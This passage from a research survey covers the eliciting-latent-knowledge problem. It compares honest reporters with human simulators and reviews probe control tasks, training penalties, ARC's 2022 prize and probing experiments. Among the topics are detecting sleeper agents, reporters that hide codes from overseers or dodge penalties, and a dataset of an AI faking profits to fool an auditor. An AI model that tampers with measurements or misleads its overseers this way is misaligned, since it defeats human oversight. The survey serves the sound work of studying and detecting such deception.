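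Checking that a reporter's answers depend on the activations wouldn't be enough to tell an honest reporter from a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. A reporter could meet this condition by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the activations but contain none of the predictor's latent knowledge.

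### What a control task still rules out

Control tasks can still be useful for truth probes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements about cities, and most of the statements about Paris happen to be true while most of those about Lagos are false. The probe might learn to recognise the cities. It would then do well on new statements from the same collection but fail on a collection with equal numbers of true and false statements about each city. A control task that gives each city a fixed random label measures how easily this kind of probe could learn to label statements by city. If control accuracy is high, the researcher should use a smaller probe or test it on new cities.

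A reporter big enough to contain a model of a person could probably also memorise the arbitrary labels of a control task. Its selectivity would then be close to zero, and its accuracy would be poor evidence about what the predictor had worked out. But a direct translator of the same size would also have low selectivity, so selectivity would not tell it apart from a human simulator.

The survey by Barez and colleagues lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing research, and says that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the target property. This is too strong if the target property is truth rather than something that correlates with it. Random labels break the link between the activations and every meaningful property at once, so a probe for human belief would show the same gap in performance between real and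 random labels as a probe for truth. The survey warns elsewhere that a probe may detect a feature that merely correlates with the target, and it lists evaluating alignment or safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probing.

The survey is more favourable to probes as detectors. Its example is a study of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a particular trigger appears in the input. The researchers took the difference between a model's activations after "yes" and after "no" in answer to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers did not need the trigger to build the detector, but they had to know which inputs contained it to test whether the detector worked.

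Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapts the control task to another safety-related probe, one meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers compute the probe's direction as the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that don't. They then score how well this direction separates a different set of prompts. The probe isn't trained on the scoring prompts, so its capacity to memorise their labels isn't the concern. Noël says the control-task standard had not been applied to this kind of probe and doesn't transfer unchanged.

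His main control keeps everything except the meaning of the direction. The published probe uses 204 pairs of prompts. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two members of pair $i$, the control direction is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and $n$ is the number of pairs. With random signs, the direction no longer points from "not a test" towards "test". It still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts. Part of the reason may be that the scoring set is easy to sort by its wording. A simple classifier that saw only which words occurred in each prompt got an AUROC of 0.993.

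Using random signs, as Noël does, would expose a truth direction that had no more content than chance, but not one that tracked belief, because flipping the signs would destroy that too. His word-counting classifier suggests a better check, since it measures how well a specific rival could do. For the SmartVault, a researcher could train a separate model on the footage and the actions, without access to the predictor's activations. If that model answers every test question correctly, no question in the test requires the predictor's hidden knowledge, so a perfect score by the reporter would be no evidence of honesty.

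*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also suggests that a probe's training data matters more than its size. It compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception on answers from personas that contradict the facts. All eight are linear, and they differ most in their training data, which affects how well each probe can separate its intended concept from correlated ones.

### A control made of human errors

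A suitable control for a human simulator would consist of cases that people get wrong. None of the work on control tasks described here proposes one for ARC's problem, but the design follows from Jayabahu's remedy of including cases on which the two candidate labels differ. For the SmartVault, it could work as follows.

As in ARC's first attempt at better labels, an operator stages the scenes and labels them. Other people see only the footage and the actions, and say whether the diamond is safe and how sure they are. The researcher then gives the reporter's accuracy separately for the scenes that these people confidently got wrong. With yes-or-no questions, this accuracy and the reporter's rate of agreement with the mistaken people add up to 100%, so giving the accuracy is enough. In the worked example, it would be 100% for the direct translator and 0% for the human simulator.

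The errors should go in both directions. In all 50 cases of the worked example, people wrongly think the diamond is safe, so a reporter that output "gone" whenever anything seemed unusual could get every case right without using any information about the cameras. The set also needs scenes in which the diamond is safe but looks stolen. If the researcher uses some errors for training, the test should contain different kinds of error as well as different scenes, because otherwise the reporter could learn to recognise just one trick.

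For language models, the history of human error is an easier source of such cases. People once confidently believed many things that we now know to be false, and researchers can label both the belief and the truth without staging anything. But a model has probably read the corrections too, so a probe could do well by tracking what people believe today.

Pimentel and colleagues supply a way to state the aim mathematically. They define a control function $c$, which keeps only part of what a representation $R$ contains, and they call the information lost in this way the gain:

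$$\mathcal{G}(T, R, c) = I(T;R) - I\big(T; c(R)\big) = H\big(T \mid c(R)\big) - H(T \mid R).$$

Their control function keeps the identity of a word and discards its context. One could instead let $c(R)$ be what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions in $R$. The gain would be the information about the truth that the activations contain beyond human belief. In the worked example, the gain is 0 bits on the checkable cases, where human belief completely determines the truth. On the later cases it is about 0.24 bits per case, all of it due to the 50 cases in which people are wrong. A test set with zero gain can't distinguish the two reporters, however large it is. A positive gain shows that the predictor's activations contain information people lack, but the researcher still has to score the reporter on the cases where people are wrong to find out whether it reports that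 information.

The control has the same limit as ARC's better labels, because a reporter that passes could be imitating the operator instead of the people who watched the footage. Jayabahu describes a similar limit in his own remedy, which needs labelled examples of deception. These may not be available if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving anyone. Even for known errors, a perfect score on 50 cases would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% at 95% confidence.

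## Whether penalties on size, time or location favour the honest reporter

A direct translator and a human simulator can give the same answer to every question that people can judge, but they compute their answers differently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) rules out a guarantee of honesty only for training strategies that ignore this difference.

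Christiano and colleagues had already looked for a strategy that uses it. They add a penalty $\Omega(r)$, which depends on the reporter's weights or on the computation it does, and minimise

$$L(r) + \lambda\,\Omega(r),$$

where $L(r)$ is the loss for bad answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels $L$ is 0 for both reporters, so training should end with whichever has the smaller $\Omega$. The direct translator has to come out ahead whatever the predictor is like. None of ARC's five penalties achieves this, though some of them fail much less clearly than others.

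### Size

A human simulator needs a whole model of a person, while a direct translator needs only a translation of each human concept, so the translator seems simpler. This suggests favouring it by penalising large weights or stopping training early. The translator's advantage should be greatest when the reporter answers only one fixed question, such as where the diamond is, because a simulator would still need most of the human model. Christiano and colleagues add that even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because people could train a general reporter to agree with it.

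A size penalty can favour the simulator, because the translator can grow without limit as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, while the simulator's size depends only on the people it simulates. If the question is how many people are in a room and the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the translation may be short. If it uses molecules, then atoms, then fields, each step lengthens the translation without enlarging the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that physics would run out of layers, but they expect other mismatches to have the same effect.

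Their Game of Life example shows the growth more concretely. To find an object in the grid, the translator needs the object's pattern cell by cell, while the simulator needs only its behaviour, such as "size 5, moves diagonally". Suppose, for illustration, that the human model takes 10,000 bits, there are five kinds of object, and each cell takes one bit. If the patterns are 10 cells square, the translator needs 500 bits and the penalty selects it. If they are 100 cells square, it needs 50,000 bits, and the same penalty with the same labels selects the human simulator.

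Linguists who prefer small probes limit what the probe can add, so they learn something about the representation when it scores badly. ARC's size penalty, by contrast, relies on a guess about which of two complete solutions is shorter, the honest reporter or the human simulator. A wrong guess doesn't show up as a bad score, because the human simulator fits every label.

A little evidence bears on whether a property gets harder to read out as models grow. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that, under standard training, the robustness of deception probes rose from 0.652 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.759 at 4 billion, then fell to 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion. After training on more varied styles of prompt, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.979 at 4 billion and 0.983 at 27 billion on styles they had not seen. So the decline came from the training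 data, and the property was just as easy to read in the larger model. But the probes responded to prompts that called for deception whether or not the model's output was deceptive, so they may have been detecting the instruction. ARC's hard cases involve concepts alien to humans, and an instruction written in English is far from alien, so this is weak evidence about them.

### Time

A penalty on computation time is meant to favour the direct translator, which might just look the answer up, whereas answering even one question by simulation requires inference in the human model.

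The objection about growth applies again. If the predictor's Bayes net has $10^{13}$ nodes, the translator may have to consult a great many of them to answer almost any question. But the computation the simulator needs may grow too. The simulator that still fits ARC's richer training data searches the human model as thoroughly as it can, whereas the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. In the example of a camera with a hundred software flaws, the predictor has already identified flaw 9. A translator can use that result, while a simulator has to go through the flaws again. The amount of computation the translator avoids might keep growing as predictors get better.

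Whether a penalty on computation time favours the honest reporter depends on the training cases. If inference in the human model is fairly easy on all of them, the simulator's running time stays roughly fixed, and translation is slower than simulation once the predictor is large enough. Very hard cases don't necessarily help either. For example, neither a human nor the predictor can infer the plain text of a well-encrypted message from the encrypted version, so neither reporter can answer questions about it. A builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage, easy for someone who knows what the predictor has worked out, and possible to label.

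Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a dataset like this, but they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones. They would also settle for the fastest reporter containing a direct translator as one of its parts, even if honesty weren't the fastest policy. They think the hardest part of the problem would then be over, and they would look for a way to extract the translator.

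### Location

A predictor computes what will happen before it computes what the camera will show, so the predicted footage comes last. This makes a reporter that relies on the footage suspect. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads, plus its own. If the penalty left out the reporter's own computation, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's computation without penalty.

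Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The human simulator has to wait for the rip, because until then it can't predict whether people will notice.

A different robber reverses the order. This one first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the rigging is complete, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. With invented times, the two cases look like this:

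| | The diamond's fate becomes certain | People's belief becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Fake screen that later rips | Minute 8 | Minute 20 |
| Flawless rigging, then theft | Minute 8 | Minute 2 |

A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. If it finds the argument about what people will think first, it says "safe" at minute 2, six minutes before the theft.

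That case isn't in the training set, but the shortcut only has to save time on some examples that are. For example, if the camera feed freezes early one night and no thief comes, people correctly label the diamond safe. A reporter with the shortcut reaches the same answer faster, so the penalty favours it. If the predictor is enormous, such shortcuts can save more time than even a long search for them takes.

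Christiano and colleagues think this bad reporter could still be useful, because it can translate and only combines translation with tricks. They suggest imitative generalization, which searches for changes to people's own model that improve their predictions. People would learn to play the penalised question-answering game themselves, using the translations and tricks the search found. When they wanted real answers, they would keep the translation and drop the tricks. This requires penalties that force bad reporters to use translation, which the team considered plausible but less than 50% likely. It also requires that people can learn the tricks as efficiently as gradient descent does.

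### Working with only one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether there is a diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, and if someone rearranged the nodes, its answers would be meaningless. The human simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works well with.

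Nobody can count predictors, so their algorithm searches for a cheap substitute instead. Let $\theta$ be the predictor's weights, and let $C(\theta, r)$ be how implausible people find the reporter's answers when it is attached to that predictor. The penalty is

$$\Omega(r) = \big[C(\theta,r) + \lVert\theta\rVert^2\big] \;-\; \min_{\theta'}\big[C(\theta',r) + \lVert\theta'\rVert^2\big] \;+\; \lVert r\rVert^2,$$

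where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared weights, stands in for complexity. The difference between the two brackets shows how much simpler the predictor could have been while the reporter still gave plausible answers.

Suppose the predictor's complexity is 100, the simulator's is 20 and the translator's is 60, and that both reporters give plausible answers. The simulator also works with a substitute predictor of complexity 10, so its penalty is $100 - 10 + 20 = 110$. The translator works only with a predictor much like the real one, of complexity at least 95, so its penalty is at most $100 - 95 + 60 = 65$. The translator has the lower penalty despite being three times as complex, because a description of how to translate from the predictor is also a partial description of the predictor.

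A bad reporter can get round this by memorising the predictor. Before each answer it spot-checks that the predictor is the one it expects. If so, it simulates a person, and if not, it outputs nonsense. It then works with exactly one predictor and avoids the penalty for simpler substitutes. With the figures above this doesn't help, because memorising the predictor adds about 100 and brings the total to 120. But suppose the predictor simulates low-level physics, with an immense number of atoms obeying a few short laws. Because the laws are short, the predictor has a complexity of only 10, and the memorising reporter's total falls to about 30. The translator's total is still at least 60, because the number of atoms makes translation long.

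Christiano and colleagues note that a good predictor also has to describe the starting conditions, including the people in the room and all the information it has about their psychology, and that this description can't be short. They doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work but don't consider the question completely settled.

This penalty resembles the random-network baseline in linguistics, though Christiano and colleagues don't make the comparison. Hewitt and Manning ran their probe on a layer with random weights because success there couldn't be due to anything the network had learned. Both methods discount success that persists when the network is replaced. But the linguist trains a new probe on the replacement, while ARC keeps the same reporter and searches for a replacement that it still works with. A predictor with random weights would not expose a human simulator, because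 it forecasts meaningless footage and the simulator would fail on it along with the translator. A useful replacement predicts the same footage but computes it in a completely different way.

### Consistency across inputs

A human simulator treats each question separately and gives the answer that people would find most convincing. Its answers may look odd only when compared across many inputs. Suppose two break-ins involve nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible case is probably reporting what people would notice.

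Christiano and colleagues give a subtler numerical example. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops it, which happens 1% of the time. Let $X$ be an innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the camera's memory. The predictor accounts for the fact that $X$ can corrupt the camera, and gives a 49% chance of tampering after it. People notice $X$ but don't see its significance, so they put the chance at 1%. After $X$, the diamond looks safe about half the time. Whenever it does, a person thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and the simulator gives the same odds.

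| Chance after $X$, as reported | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both, if the two were independent | Both, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The simulator's answers make the two events almost mutually exclusive, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. This correlation comes from reasoning backwards from the footage. People can penalise it without understanding $X$. They only have to notice that the diamond looks safe after $X$ much more often than they expected, and from that they can infer the direction of the correlations a simulator would produce.

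Checking a reporter's answers for consistency across inputs might make honesty the strategy that takes the least work. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent without access to the other inputs they will be compared with, and the number of possible combinations is exponentially large. Two suspects questioned separately by police face a similar problem, because neither hears what the other was asked. Christiano and colleagues compare such checks to a result in complexity theory, where a weak verifier can check far harder claims by questioning several provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

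A bad reporter might also learn to look consistent. It could start from the simulated human answers, search for sets of facts where simulation would leave a revealing correlation, and adjust its answers to hide it. To do this, it has to know where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. But a model only slightly better than people's own might reveal enough errors. If the human model has size $N$, one of size $2N$ is tiny compared with a predictor of size $10^{12}N$. Such a reporter could even look more consistent than an honest one, because people judge consistency by their own mistaken expectations. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may yet give honesty a large advantage.

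A later experiment shows that labels can fit together without being the intended ones if nothing else picks out the concept. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* looks for labels that are consistent with each other. The researchers gave it pairs of poems and asked only which was better, when the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. With Llama 70B, the method did no better than random guessing. The researchers had designed the task to be impossible, since nothing told the model about this preference, so the result isn't evidence that truth is hard to find.

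In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A direct translator's answers should fit this expectation because the predictor itself links the two facts, perhaps by a strong connection between two neurons, whereas a simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for stories that people find coherent. The team hoped to favour reporters that were consistent for the first kind of reason, but had no definition of a "reason".

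### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its contest in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize even if it had a counterexample. Most proposals explored ideas that ARC had already considered.

The largest group of prizewinners wanted to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. In the most common version, a second model has to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. True answers should help a lot, whereas a human simulator's answers reveal nothing beyond what people could see.

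The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that a reporter can be informative without being honest. It could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Several entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. But a reporter could still carry a message by inventing facts that are barely connected to anything people can observe, such as, in ARC's extreme example, what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions wouldn't be enough, because wherever tampering is possible, much about the room can't be determined from the footage, including whether any tampering has taken place.

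Researchers have since built something close to this proposal. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, in which one network turns an activation into an English description and another turns the description back into an activation. Training them together encourages descriptions that preserve what the second network needs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when both networks started as exact copies of the model under study, so researchers first trained them on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation. The network that writes the descriptions therefore starts out by imitating an account of the input.

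Good reconstruction doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which explanations were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the reconstruction loop worked, and ordinary linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. An explanation can evidently identify a state without describing it well, as in ARC's counterexample, although these results don't show a deliberate code.

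Some verbalisers convey more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers trained on four base models, unchanged, to twelve copies fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Three copies of the same model read identical text and produced three different answers, so the verbaliser can't have been working from the text alone. An auditor would welcome this transfer between models, but it is in tension with ARC's penalty on working with many predictors. However, a fine-tuned copy probably keeps most of the original's representation, so it is a much milder change than the penalty is meant to address.

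Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. Training could penalize large changes in the answers between inputs for which the predictor's activations are close together. Suppose a robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then in half a second on the next attempt, then in a quarter, and so on. The tenth attempt takes about 2 milliseconds and fits between two frames. It is almost identical to the ninth, and the direct translator's answers hardly change. The human simulator's answer changes from "gone" in the first nine attempts to "safe" in the tenth when it is asked about the diamond.

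However, similar activations can represent very different situations. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" changes the activations only slightly but reverses the meaning, so an honest translation has to change abruptly too. Making the predictor learn a smoother representation may not work either, because the facts themselves can change abruptly. For example, a slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center knew of no definition of continuity that would reliably favour the translator.

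Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter gets it. The compressed version would have to keep enough information to answer a large set of questions, but too little to reconstruct the footage. A reporter that couldn't recover the footage would have trouble predicting what people would conclude from watching it.

The same problem then arises in the compressor. It could simulate a person, work out which answers that person would consider likely, and find the shortest code for them. The result would contain no spare information about the footage and would reproduce every human error. It would also be shorter than anything that supported honest translation, because it would discard all the predictor's knowledge that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure this is computationally feasible, since the obvious method has to list every possible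 world. It expects the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

Three more prizes went to a proposal that addresses growth in the predictor, where the size penalty is weak. It trains a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalises only the difference between one reporter and the next. The first predictor is simple enough that honest reporting is the shortest policy. After that, a small update to the honest reporter should always incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulation. Many machine learning researchers informally hold a similar view, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, quite different way of predicting. Even if the predictor relies on the new method only slightly at first, an honest reporter needs a complete new translation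 for it at once, and adding a human simulator for that part may incur a smaller penalty.

### Using several penalties at once

If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter will most likely give the answers people would have given, so an alarm that people wouldn't have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it. This would let developers use a penalty without knowing that it favours honesty. The argument fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

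It also needs at least one reporter that detects the problem, but reporters trained on the same activations may share a bias towards the most prominent feature. No penalty on size or time addresses that bias. Canavan and colleagues found it with political statements and again with Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. When they asked for labels of sexual explicitness, all but one of the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

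## Experiments in which truth and a person's belief are pulled apart

Arguments about penalties show which reporters training might produce. To find out which one it produces in a given network, researchers can train a probe on cases where the truth and a person's belief agree, then test it on cases where they differ. If the probe gives the true answers, training found the honest solution in that network. If it gives the person's mistaken answers, the probe is a real example of the failure ARC worries about. But researchers can only score questions they can answer themselves, so neither result shows what would happen in a network with information its testers lack. The closest they can get to testing such a network is to leave some of what they know out of the probe's training.

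### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer like one of two people. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

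Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. He thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. He accepts a sum if the stated result is the correct one with its first digit raised by one, so he agrees that 25 + 31 = 66. Some prompts are direct questions about his opinion, such as "Does Bob think that Nairobi is in the Northern hemisphere?" The model's "yes" is an accurate report of what Bob thinks, although Nairobi is south of the equator.

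Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts. In these prompts, the correct answer is also what Alice thinks and what the model is about to write, so a probe that fits the labels could be detecting any of the three. Bob's prompts separate the correct answer from the other two. In the most demanding test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. An addition question, for instance, counts as harder if the smaller number is larger. The hard questions stand in for the ones people can't answer.

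The score is the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is an average AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and scored against the truth. The ceiling is 0.87, the average for a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half of the gap. These are the averages for each kind of probe. "Paired" means that the probe was given each question twice, once with each possible answer attached.

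| Probe | Labels | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| Difference between the average true and false activations | Alice's easy questions | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Alice's easy questions | 60% |
| Logistic regression, paired | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference between averages, paired | Alice's easy questions | 72% |
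| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | None, except to tell "true" from "false" | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | None, except to tell "true" from "false" | 15% |
| Paired PCA, trained on Alice's easy questions | None, except to tell "true" from "false" | 54% |
| Paired PCA, trained on all questions | None, except to tell "true" from "false" | 36% |

Every kind of probe tended towards the truth. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.79, and it recovered 89% of the gap when the questions were no harder than those it was trained on. Much of its remaining error isn't dishonesty in ARC's sense, because the ceiling is 0.87. The 8 points between the probe and that ceiling are the part that matters to ARC, and they are unevenly spread across subjects. The same probe recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere questions, where Bob's opinion is the explicit subject, but 49% on subtraction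 and 40% on science questions.

CCS was appealing mainly because it could train on questions nobody can label, but doing so made it much worse. Scores on Alice's easy questions were still a useful guide for CCS and paired PCA, because when these methods did well on them, they nearly always did well on Bob's hard questions too. High scores on Alice's questions were a poor guide for the supervised probes, since some of those probes gave Bob's answers on the hard questions.

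Whether a supervised probe did this depended largely on the layer. Probes on middle layers mostly kept giving the correct answer, while some probes on later layers copied the model's output. The truth could still be decoded from the last layer, where a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts got 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Both answers were therefore available to a late-layer probe that copied Bob, and both fit the labels it was trained on.

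Mallen and colleagues suggest a way to choose the layer without using any of Bob's questions. They take the earliest layer whose margin over guessing, on the kind of question used for training, is at least 95% of the best layer's margin. The rule works well here, but they proposed it after seeing which layers gave correct answers on Bob's prompts. Anyone applying it to a new network would have to assume that the network's middle layers behave the same way.

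Varied wording also reduced the share recovered on Mistral 7B. When each question came in one of ten or more styles, the share recovered by CCS fell from 67% to −1%, while the share recovered by paired logistic regression fell only from 87% to 83%.

The design also makes the honest answer easier to find than it might be in a real SmartVault. The base models had learned geography and arithmetic well before fine-tuning introduced Bob, and the fine-tuning adjusted them only lightly. (When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the average share over all probes fell from 56% to 53%.) Bob is also absent from Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on those prompts is unlikely to find a direction specific to Bob's opinion. It could only learn something like "what the named person thinks". In the SmartVault, the same person watches the footage in every case, so a probe could learn to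 track that person from the start.

Another approach flags suspicious answers without trying to recover the correct ones. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged new questions whose probe outputs were far from the usual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Detection was nearly perfect where Bob's answers really differed from Alice's and weaker where the model had barely learned his mistakes, so the method wasn't just responding to his name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many more detectors of this type. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and they advise against relying on them yet when the stakes are high.

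### A diamond in a Python list

The closest experimental version of the rigged camera comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) wrote thousands of short Python programs in which a "vault" is a list that initially contains a `Diamond` object. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. The program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description of the contents.

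In a real success, the diamond is still in the list and all three measurements look right. In a fake one, the robber has removed the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness is in its place, and somebody has overwritten the other two functions so that they report a diamond whatever the vault contains.

Roger and colleagues fine-tuned Codegen 350M, a small model for code, to predict these printouts, including whether all three would look right. This model, the predictor, performed well, with an AUROC of 0.97 on single measurements. A person who saw only the printouts would believe that the diamond was safe whenever all three looked right, so the human simulator's answer is what the predictor has learned to predict. The predictor's activations are therefore bound to contain that answer in an easily readable form. It is an open question whether they also contain the truth in such a form.

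The probes had true labels for only 5,000 simple programs, in which nobody ever fakes the measurements. They also saw 20,000 harder programs without true labels, of which 40% were honest successes and 10% were fakes. Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a random honest success above a random fake. Because all the measurements look right in both cases, a probe that simulated the person would score about 0.5.

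Researchers have tried several ways to steer a probe away from the person's answer. One deletes the direction that separates "all measurements look right" from the rest, much as Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information, and trains a new probe on what remains. Another looks for programs where the measurements disagree, since someone must have interfered with at least one of them, and trains a probe to recognise interference. A third, "exclusion fine-tuning", changes the training of the predictor itself. It stops training the overall prediction on any hard program where some measurement fails, in the hope that this prediction will then depend on the real outcome and not on interference with the measurements.

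On the diamond programs, four methods did much better than simple baselines such as fine-tuning on the easy cases. Roger and colleagues write in their main text that all four fell far below a detector trained on the true labels, but their summary table shows them coming close to it.

A probe failed clearly on a second dataset, in which GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead, for example with a forged bank website. The "measurements" are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would believe after checking the website, telephoning the bank and going through the transactions. When Roger and colleagues trained the probe on the easy stories, it scored well below 0.5 on the hard ones, worse than a human simulator would have. It usually rated the successful frauds as more genuine than the real profits. This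 may be partly because they had deliberately included many honest successes that sound crooked, with hacking and identity theft.

That failure reflects a flaw in the probe rather than a gap in the model's knowledge, because a detector trained on the true labels was almost perfect on the same stories. The result on another of their datasets is harder to interpret. The task there is to say whether a function is correct, and a fake success is a wrong function that passes its tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method did well, but the model was also poor at predicting the tests, and even training on the true labels didn't help much, so the model may not have known which functions were wrong.

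The successes depend on features that ARC's worst case lacks. Training a probe on interference requires examples of botched interference, and about 15% of the hard diamond programs had some measurements that looked right and others that didn't. A thief who acted only when they could fool every sensor would leave no such examples. Roger and colleagues also left out of the test the cases where the diamond was safe although someone had rigged a measurement, because an alarm for rigging would be as useful to an owner as an alarm for theft, since either alarm removes the reason to rig anything. This is sensible for the SmartVault, but it means a high score doesn't show that a probe can detect whether the diamond is safe.

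### Reading what someone else believes

Neither experiment tests whether a network that hasn't been specially prepared represents a person's false beliefs in a form a small probe could read.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of a character's beliefs in Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. Zhu and colleagues gave the model a version of the story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

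| Version | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | Oat milk | No | No |
| Noor doesn't see it | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor doesn't see it | Oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained one probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. In all but the earliest layers, probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but were more than 80% accurate on a small group in the middle layers. Probes could predict both the truth and her belief from some heads.

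The result for Noor's belief is more impressive than the result for truth. In this example, the true statement always names the later milk, so a probe could pass by detecting which milk came last. Noor's belief depends on the combination of the milk and whether she was watching. If the model stored these two facts separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. An accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that the model had already combined them, although selecting the best few heads from a large number always makes them look somewhat better than they are.

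Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probes detect. They pushed the activations towards "Noor believes it and it is false" while the model answered questions about such stories. On Mistral, accuracy when the character is mistaken rose from 33% to 66%, and random pushes had no effect. Accuracy when the character is right fell from 95% to 85%. On DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character is mistaken and fell from 73% to 63% when the character is right, while the share of stories on which the model got both versions right hardly changed (37% to 38%). The direction therefore affects how the model answers questions about beliefs, but on DeepSeek the push seems mostly to have shifted answers towards "mistaken" rather than made the model better at telling the two cases apart.

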